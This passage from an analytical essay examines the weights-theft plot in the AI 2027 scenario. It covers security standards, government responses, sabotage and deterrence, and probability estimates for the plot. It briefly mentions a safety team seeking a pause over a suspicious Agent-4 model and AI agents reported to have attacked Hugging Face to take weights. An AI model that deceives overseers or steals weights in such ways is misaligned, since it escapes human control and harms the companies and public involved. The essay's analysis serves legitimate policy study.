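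A rough calculation supports the second reading, at least for distillation itself. It starts with an even chance that the administration would retaliate hard for weights theft. If that kind of administration would still respond mildly to distillation 70% of the time, and a more cautious one 95% of the time, seeing a mild response lowers the estimated chance of hard retaliation only from 50% to 42%. The figures are invented, but the change is small for any figures that make a mild response to distillation normal for both kinds of administration.

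The decision not to blacklist DeepSeek is better evidence for the first reading. DeepSeek was accused of helping China's armed forces, the government had the legal power to blacklist it, and the officials responsible had already approved doing so. If the administration would not risk the truce over that, it would at least be reluctant to risk it over a stolen model. But its reluctance had limits. It issued the chip rule as Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, and the rule may hurt Chinese laboratories more than a blacklisting would have.

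The crackdown could also make weights theft more likely, because a laboratory that can no longer learn much from Claude's answers has more to gain from stealing Claude's weights. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood described China's methods of taking American AI as "inherently escalatory" and expected them eventually to involve substantial help from the country's security services. The chip rule makes a finished American model more attractive to companies that can't rent enough computing power to train their own, but it also leaves them with fewer chips to run a stolen one.

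## What Washington might do, and whether theft would be the cause

Within a month of the theft in *AI 2027*, the White House tightens security at OpenBrain, puts military and intelligence staff inside the company and attacks DeepCent. The smaller American lead later becomes an argument for continuing the race. A real president could choose any one of these responses without the others, and some conflict. For example, the best security slows research, so a government in a hurry may accept weaker protection.

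### What the strictest security would cost

A company that wanted to stop China's top-priority operations would need SL5 security. Under RAND's benchmark, research copies of the weights would sit on a network with no outside connection. At most 50 gigabytes a month could leave it, and several people would have to approve each removal. At that rate, taking out the three-terabyte Agent-2 would take five years. Even authorized staff could not work with the system alone. Armed guards would protect the site, and inspectors would check every device for bugs and swapped cables, perhaps weekly. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the system, even to repair a failure.

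The company would also write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, and keep vetting its hardware manufacturers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people could have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impossible. Dean has OpenBrain cut the number of employees with broad access to its latest secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 by the end of that year.

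*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed draft plan, written with help from senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would confine each set of machines that handles the weights to a single building, and large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives. This conflicts with OpenBrain's setup, which uses three data centres full of Agent-2 copies to produce training data and two more to update the weights. OpenBrain keeps the fast links between its training sites even after the theft. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying updates between sites once a day.

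The draft also requires the company to test and sign every program before it runs next to the weights, which would seriously burden researchers who write new experiments all day. Safety researchers would suffer too. According to RAND, much of the popular software for studying a model's inner workings needs full access to the weights and would already break the rules at SL3. *Implications of the AI security gap* also predicts that state-proof security would slow "a lot" both safety research and the work that makes models more capable.

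There is no good estimate of the total burden. If SL5 slowed OpenBrain's research by 20%, the company would lose two months of progress over ten months, as much as its whole lead over DeepCent in August 2027. The burden might be lighter for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, since it has fewer reasons to connect that model to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have such a company in mind, one close to fully automating AI research. The burden would probably also be lighter for China, because it has already gathered much of its computing power at one isolated site. Dean expects China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States.

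Dean chose a year for the move from SL3 to SL5 partly because workshop participants doubted Washington would act urgently enough to finish in six months. The participants also gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, a giant computing project for OpenAI, would meet SL5 standards before 2028. Dean raised that estimate because AI and government involvement both advance quickly in the scenario.

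A year looks optimistic if the work starts only after the theft. Thiergart and colleagues focus on requirements that a company must plan for years ahead, such as constructing suitable buildings and getting chip makers to add security features that today's AI chips lack. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. After those years of preparation, they want laboratories to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. AI engineers as capable as OpenBrain's could speed up the design work, though probably not the construction as much. A president who ordered SL5 in February 2027 would therefore depend heavily on what the company had done before the theft.

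### The Pentagon as a partner

In *AI 2027*, the government's influence over OpenBrain comes largely through the Department of Defense, which begins hiring the company directly for hacking, data analysis and research in late 2026. The White House then uses the contract to impose its security terms in February, the clearances in May and a joint Oversight Committee in October. OpenBrain cooperates to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which could also help it by cutting red tape or slowing its competitors.

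In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence work. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

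If China had stolen Claude's weights that autumn, the White House could hardly have added security terms to a defence contract with a company the Pentagon was trying to exclude, so it would have needed Anthropic's agreement or some other legal power. Officials who already saw the company's control of its models as a danger might have treated the theft as a reason to take away some of that control. Anthropic could reasonably have feared that military staff sent to guard the weights would come to decide how the Pentagon could use them.

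But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the two sides could disagree about that and still cooperate against spies. The government has resources that any AI company would want after a theft. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, thinks companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, according to Mehta. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting of employees can ever be good enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority.

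A theft would probably bring government security staff into the company, because the company would need them and could not easily refuse. But the theft would not settle who controls the model. The scenario skips that problem by having OpenBrain accept tighter government control in February without objecting.

### Sabotage as punishment and as deterrence

Dean's own figures suggest that the President's cyberattacks on DeepCent were unlikely to achieve much in early 2027. He measures an AI system's hacking ability by its "hacking horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long a team of five top professionals would need. Ten workshop participants he surveyed estimated that the United States would need a hacking horizon about 23 times China's for sabotage to add a month to its lead within three months.

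| Date | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | American advantage | Forecast slowdown of DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% |

A 3% slowdown sets DeepCent back about one day of research a month. The President is using a weapon that will not be strong enough until late in the year, and by then China has had months to prepare. The isolated site's share of China's AI computing power grows from 40% in February to 60% in August, but China began building it before the theft and had feared American sabotage all along.

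*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, describes a more ambitious use of sabotage, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A government that saw a rival getting dangerously close to superintelligence would disrupt the rival's project. It could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence. The three deny that they are calling for attacks and compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction, which described how the threat of nuclear war might keep the peace.

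The February attacks in *AI 2027* do not fit this theory well. They punish China for a theft it has already committed, while MAIM is supposed to stop a project that would threaten everyone else. Agent-2 is also far from superintelligence. If either country has a reason under MAIM to sabotage its rival that February, it is China, because OpenBrain is ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If better security made them very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, governments could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, where US cyberattacks fail against an isolated Chinese site and the White House asks the Pentagon six months later for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. In October, OpenBrain's executives and researchers assume that sabotaging DeepCent would probably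 require such strikes, which they consider too extreme to be likely.

Locking down an American laboratory after a theft could therefore undermine deterrence, because a project that is hard to steal from is often also hard to sabotage. But a government that believed in MAIM could prefer limits on outgoing data to full SL5. These limits would protect the weights, because a thief has to get a very large file out. They would still leave the project open to sabotage, which may only require getting a small piece of code in.

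The theft also makes deterrence harder by creating a second project that can build on the same model. If China disabled OpenBrain's data centres, DeepCent could keep improving its copy of Agent-2, and Washington would need a credible threat against DeepCent to prevent that. In the forecast, Washington has little ability to make such a threat without bombs until December.

### A smaller lead as a reason to race or to stop

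A company that is six months ahead can stop for four months to investigate a suspicious model and still be in front when it resumes. With a two-month lead, the same pause could leave it behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner used this argument in *Situational Awareness* to press for better security. He thought American laboratories would have time to deal with safety problems if they led by a year or two, but not if they led by only a month or two.

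OpenBrain's leaders face this choice when the safety team asks for a pause over Agent-4. The team wants to return to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent, possibly less capable, successor. The February theft gave the leaders more to lose by stopping, but that affects their decision only once someone wants to stop.

The same theft could instead be a reason to slow down. If a company can't keep its best model away from a rival, each improvement may soon benefit the rival too, so the company loses less by delaying than it seems. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, contained a version of this idea. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety and security measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

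Racing with poor security may still have some value, however. DeepCent has so few chips that it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace even with Agent-2, so the United States gains more from each new model than China gains by stealing it. OpenBrain also has American competitors, three to nine months behind at the start of the scenario, who might not wait while it improved its security. A rule against building models that nobody can protect would work better if it applied to all of these companies.

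*Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that cooperation would serve the major powers better than a race. A theft might make that case more persuasive in Washington, because a country that expects to lose its lead gives up less by agreeing to a pause. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China wants a treaty in August because it expects to fall further behind. American officials prefer to extend their lead, and China's approaches do not produce a treaty.

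Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to Washington, losing it is worth nothing, and an agreement that both sides keep is worth 60. With an 80% chance of winning, Washington would rather race. If a theft cut that chance to 55%, the agreement would be better. But officials who had just caught China stealing might doubt its promises. If they saw a 20% chance that China would break the agreement and win, the agreement's value would fall to 48 points, less than the 55 expected from racing, and they would choose to race.

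The effect of a theft on negotiations depends partly on whether each government can check what the other is doing. Diplomats in the scenario point out that large data centres are hard to hide, which would help. Without inspections that both sides trust, a theft seems more likely to discourage a slowdown than to encourage one, because officials would have less room to slow down without losing their lead, and a new reason for suspicion.

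### *AI 2027* without the theft

By the time OpenBrain's model weights are stolen in February in *AI 2027*, AI has already risen from fifth to second place among the administration's priorities, and the President has ordered stricter security. To isolate the theft's effect, the table lists the main American measures that year and what would probably have happened to each if OpenBrain's defences had held and everything else had stayed the same.

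| US measure in 2027 | Main reason in the scenario | Without the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter security terms, February | OpenBrain's briefing on Agent-2 | Unchanged, since they came first |
| Military and intelligence staff at OpenBrain, February | Preventing another theft | Probably later |
| Fewer fast connections out of data centres, by May | Preventing another theft | Probably later, as the White House orders further limits in August |
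| Cyberattacks on DeepCent, February | Retaliation | Not in February, perhaps later |
| Forces moved around Taiwan, February | Tension after the cyberattacks | Probably none at that time |
| Security clearances, May | Fear of losing algorithmic secrets | Unchanged |
| Tighter chip exports and wiretaps of employees, August | Speed of AI research | Largely unchanged |
| Plans to take over other companies' data centres and to strike Chinese ones, August | Speed of AI research and a possible threat to the American lead | Probably still drawn up, but less urgent |
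| Oversight Committee at OpenBrain, October | Leaked memo about Agent-4 and fear of the company's power | Unchanged |

Only the cyberattacks and the military moves around Taiwan clearly depend on the theft. Even without it, the cyberattacks might have come later, since Dean expects more sabotage as both countries' AI systems get better at hacking. He also says the government helps OpenBrain with security partly because of the theft and partly because its models are becoming more valuable.

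The August measures are harder to separate from the theft than the table suggests. The White House prepares to take over data centres in case China threatens the American lead, and DeepCent would have been further behind without Agent-2. A larger lead might also have changed the October decision about Agent-4, which depends on two votes. If two members voted to continue mainly because DeepCent was only two months behind, the theft decided the result. In the other ending, however, the committee slows down despite the same gap.

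Removing the theft could even make a confrontation more likely. Chinese hawks already want to act against Taiwan in August. If China had failed to steal the model, it would have had a weaker one and been further behind the United States. The hawks might then have won the argument sooner, and the United States would have faced a military crisis.

Events in 2026 also suggest that security can tighten without a known theft of a leading model's weights. Constantin reports that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and what the *Financial Times* calls "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. The group behind the SL5 draft began work in March 2025. Theft in a broad sense still matters, because smaller espionage incidents, including a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, helped make the companies more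 concerned about spying.

Washington has been reacting to smaller provocations too. A November report on Chinese AI models by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) recommends sharing threat information, strengthening defences and penalising those who extract capabilities from American models. About five pages cover the first two recommendations and about one covers penalties. Capabilities can also cause alarm by themselves, as they do in August in the scenario. According to Mehta, the latest worries about security at OpenAI and Anthropic came after US officials disclosed that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards.

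In *AI 2027*, the theft therefore triggers the February retaliation, which does little damage, and hastens most of the other measures. It brings forward the government's help with security, probably by no more than six months, since the speed of AI research alarms the White House in August anyway. Six months is a long time in this story, because OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 3 to 25 between January and August. But the measures that bring the two countries closest to war result from this faster research, and the theft contributes to them mainly by shrinking the American lead.

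## How likely the whole sequence is

The full theft scenario needs six events: a theft, its detection, notification of the government, a judgement about the culprit, a hostile response and a faster AI race. The probability of all six is the product of each event's probability given that all the earlier ones have happened.

P(plot) = P(theft) × P(detection | theft) × P(notification | theft, detection) × P(attribution | first three events) × P(response | first four) × P(faster race | first five)

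The vertical bar means "given that". The fourth term, for example, is the chance of identifying the thief given that the company has noticed and reported the break-in. That chance is probably higher than for break-ins in general, because a theft that sets off an alarm tends to leave records.

Once the theft has happened, five terms remain. At 80% each, they multiply to about 33%, so even someone fairly confident in every step should expect the sequence to fail about two times in three.

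In practice, the links differ in likelihood. The table gives three sets of estimates, all starting from a Chinese theft of the best American model's weights. They are rough judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Link, given all the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company discovers the theft within days | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The company promptly tells the government | 85% | 90% | 95% |
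| Officials become confident that China did it while the model is still close to the best | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| The President takes hostile measures against China | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| The United States then races faster | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All five | 1% | 8% | 26% |

The estimate for detection has a wide range because spies often stay hidden for months, but a very large file is hard to move unnoticed. A company whose best model was stolen would probably tell the government because it would need help. American intelligence would have several weeks to spot the model in China before it became outdated. The estimates for hostile measures are lower because presidents have mostly responded to espionage with criminal charges and sanctions.

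Detection and the President's response affect the result most. Moving either one from its low to its high value, with the others at their middle values, raises the total from about 4 or 5% to 11%. Doing the same for notification raises it only from 7% to 8%, so it hardly matters here whether the company would call the White House at once. All of these totals overstate the chance that the theft was the trigger, since Washington might have done the same things without it.

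A simpler scenario, in which Washington learns of the theft and steps in to improve the company's security, is much more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that it learns of the theft within six months, from any source, and an 85% chance that it then steps in. The chance of both is about 64%. This scenario doesn't require officials to identify the thief or anyone to launch an attack.

### The polls behind *AI 2027*

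Dean based parts of his security forecast on anonymous polls at two workshops. The first workshop took place on 16 November 2024 at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Twenty-seven of the 30 participants answered the poll, and 21 of them (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030.

The second group met online on 23 January 2025 and this time estimated probabilities. It had ten participants, and Dean reports a response rate of 90%, so perhaps only nine answered. They gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out in under a month if a state stole a leading American model's weights in 2027. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would intervene urgently and bring security up to SL5 within six months if it found out that China had stolen an AI able to solve all of Cybench, a set of 40 problems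 from professional hacking competitions.

The same group estimated a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include a foreign spy or someone under coercion, even if officials had selected them to avoid this. Their estimate for a Chinese project was 31.7%.

Dean adjusted the first two results for the scenario. He raised the 46.9% slightly because the government in *AI 2027* is already paying close attention to AI, so he expected it to find out within four weeks. He based his twelve-month estimate for reaching SL5 on the 32.8%.

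Both adjustments are reasonable, but the first turns a roughly even chance into a certainty. A reader of the story can't tell that the people Dean consulted thought it slightly more likely than not that Washington would still be unaware of the theft after a month. They might have given a much lower chance of Washington finding out the same morning.

Multiplying the two results gives 0.469 × 0.328, or about 15%. This is a rough figure, not the experts' probability for the published plot. With nine or ten respondents, replacing a couple of them could have changed the averages considerably. The corrected product would be about 8% if both averages were ten points too high, and about 24% if both were ten points too low.

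The second question also describes a stronger security response than the one in the story, where OpenBrain takes about a year to reach SL5. Participants would presumably have given a higher figure for sending military and intelligence staff to the company. But Dean did not ask them how likely a president was to respond to a theft with cyberattacks or by moving forces around Taiwan, the hostile part of the plot. On sabotage, he asked only how large a hacking advantage the United States would need for it to work.

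The conditions don't match either. The first estimate covers theft by any state and discovery within a month. The second assumes that officials already know China was responsible, however long that took, so it doesn't include the probability of attributing the theft. Officials might also act more urgently if they learned of the theft quickly than if they learned of it a year later.

The 78% from the first workshop is the share of people who agreed with a statement, so it can't serve as the missing probability of theft either. If all 27 had put the chance of a theft before 2030 at 55%, they could all have agreed that it would "most likely" happen, and the poll would have shown 100%.

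### Newer forecasts

In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that its weights had been stolen in a cyberattack. A theft counted only if it was detected and disclosed, so the traders may have thought theft itself was more likely. But the market also counted thefts by criminals, and only about 36 people had traded on it.

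An automated trader bet against the market because all three steps had to happen. It first estimated the chance at 25% and later at 18%. One of its reasons was that the security forecast for *AI 2027* puts China's theft in early 2027, after the market's deadline, so at least one participant relied on the forecast that a market might be expected to test.

In late 2025, 82 forecasters on the site Metaculus (2025) gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. This covers takeovers for any reason, so the chance of a takeover prompted by theft must be lower. The forecast is little help in judging how likely the President's response in February 2027 is, because he leaves OpenBrain in private hands.

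By September 2026, forecasters were also considering theft by AI agents rather than by a state. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken any of OpenAI's weights.

Larger surveys have focused on other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public on topics including catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy, but does not list weights theft among them. Dean's small online poll still seems to be the most direct evidence of how soon experts expect Washington to find out about a theft.

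### Links that rise and fall together

Breaking a story into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump about a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

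Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't revise their estimates for later stages enough to reflect the success of earlier ones, they overlook other possible routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

The first mistake could matter a lot for the theft plot. Suppose half of all thefts are conspicuous and have a 95% chance of passing each of the five remaining links, while the other half are stealthy and have a 65% chance at each. The average for each link is still 80%, but the whole sequence now happens 44% of the time instead of 33%. A theft that has passed the first four links was probably conspicuous, so its chance of passing the last one is about 90%.

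There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. A company that monitors its servers well enough to notice a theft quickly will probably also have good records for investigators. A government that has just been briefed on the model will understand the loss sooner and take it more seriously.

But some links can make others less likely. The more valuable the model, the more likely the President is to retaliate, which gives China a stronger reason to hide the theft. Secret intelligence could make him sure who stole the weights but also reluctant to respond in a way that would reveal the source. It isn't obvious that the links make each other more likely overall.

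Allowing for other routes changes the middle estimate only slightly. If American agencies quickly discovered a fifth of the thefts that the company missed or failed to report, the total would rise from 8% to 9%. Yudkowsky's warning about cautious guesses matters more, because someone who was 95% sure that a president would retaliate, and accepted the other middle figures, would get a total of 18%.

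Others have defended the method. One reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Multiplying the estimates is correct as long as each one takes account of the earlier steps, and it helps people see which step they disagree about.

A defender of *AI 2027* can also accept that the whole sequence is unlikely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working through a specific possibility in detail is useful even if that possibility is unlikely.

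This is a good defence of writing the scenario but a weaker defence of planning around it. A government that expects to learn of a theft the same morning might prepare options for retaliation, but one that expects to find out a year later would do better to make sure AI companies keep network records for more than 90 days.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable, although each added event can only make the whole story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension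 of relations, and its estimates were higher.

An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for a suspension. The invasion gave them a believable cause for an event that was otherwise hard to imagine.

Adding a motive had a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction to 171 students and asked them to rank the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. On average, the students ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police.

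In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model gives the American president a motive to order cyberattacks on a Chinese AI company. Such attacks in 2027 can't be more likely as retaliation for a theft than for any reason at all, since the latter also includes attacks meant to slow China down, attacks over Taiwan and attacks for reasons nobody has thought of. But a reader may find the retaliation easier to believe because it comes with a motive.

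A more charitable explanation of the Istanbul result is that the forecasters who read about Poland may have thought of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group, which saw a different description, had overlooked. In that case the other group's estimate was too low, and the detailed version helped. *AI 2027* may likewise have alerted readers to a real danger. If so, they should raise their estimate of US escalation in general, and keep their estimate of this particular path below it.

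Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but were a poor main tool for estimating probabilities. This was partly because people can easily picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, but find it harder to picture the many unlikely ways it could fail.

People may make this error less often when they think in numbers of cases rather than percentages. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases can be "made to disappear" in this way. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments about heart attacks, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men had a given history.

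Under the middle estimates, about eight of every 100 thefts of a leading American model would lead to the whole sequence. The company fails to detect 50 of the thefts within the first few days and fails to report another five promptly. In 13 or 14 cases, officials don't become confident of the culprit in time. In about 19, they are confident but the President takes no hostile measures, and in five he does but the race gets no faster.

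### Four other plots

Thefts that don't follow the published plot could unfold quite differently, as in the four examples below. These examples can overlap, since a theft that investigators discover late may also have a disputed culprit. Adding up separate guesses for each would overstate the chance that at least one of them happens. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error as the opposite of the one Yudkowsky warns about.

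**The theft comes to light a year later.** In February 2028 a Chinese engineer defects and describes a model that is plainly Agent-2. OpenBrain has deleted most of its network records from the time. Washington starts with a damage assessment to find out what else the thieves took and whether they still have access. Dean expects OpenBrain's research multiplier to reach 1,000 by December 2027, compared with Agent-2's three, so punishing China for the use it might still make of that model would achieve little. Officials worry more that they have been overestimating the American lead for a year. If AI progress ran at a fifth of the scenario's speed, Agent-2 would be only as outdated after a year as it is after ten weeks in the scenario. Its multiplier would still be about 60% of the current one, and the White House would have more reason to act.

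**Officials disagree about the culprit.** OpenBrain notices the theft within days, but the file went to servers that a criminal group had rented, and the employee whose account the thieves used says someone stole his password. One agency suspects China with moderate confidence and another suspects Russia. The President first orders better security and an FBI investigation. Russia can't make its own advanced chips, as the description of a Manifold market on Russian weights theft notes, so a stolen model would let it use its few chips to run copies instead of training a model from scratch. Only about three people had traded on that market, so its price is weak evidence of how likely such a theft is, but its rules set a useful standard for clear attribution. Under them, an accusation against unnamed "state-sponsored actors" isn't enough for a yes, and a denial by the victim company counts heavily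 against one. The "unmistakable" signs of a state operation in *AI 2027* would not meet that standard.

**The White House knows but keeps quiet.** OpenBrain reports the theft at once, and within three weeks the agencies are confident that China has the model. The President is due to meet Xi Jinping the following month and does not want to lose a trade agreement. He first has the Attorney General delay OpenBrain's disclosure to investors, while intelligence staff quietly join the company's security team. The Trump administration reportedly halted sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacking for a similar reason. The theft could still speed up American AI development, since officials would know that the lead had shrunk. But the public would not learn why until the delay ran out or somebody leaked it.

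**No theft takes place.** Chinese companies stay close to the American ones through their own research, rented chips and distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model. The US government responds first with a warning, as it did in July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. No single event forces the President to decide how to respond, and the government can tighten chip controls one rule at a time.
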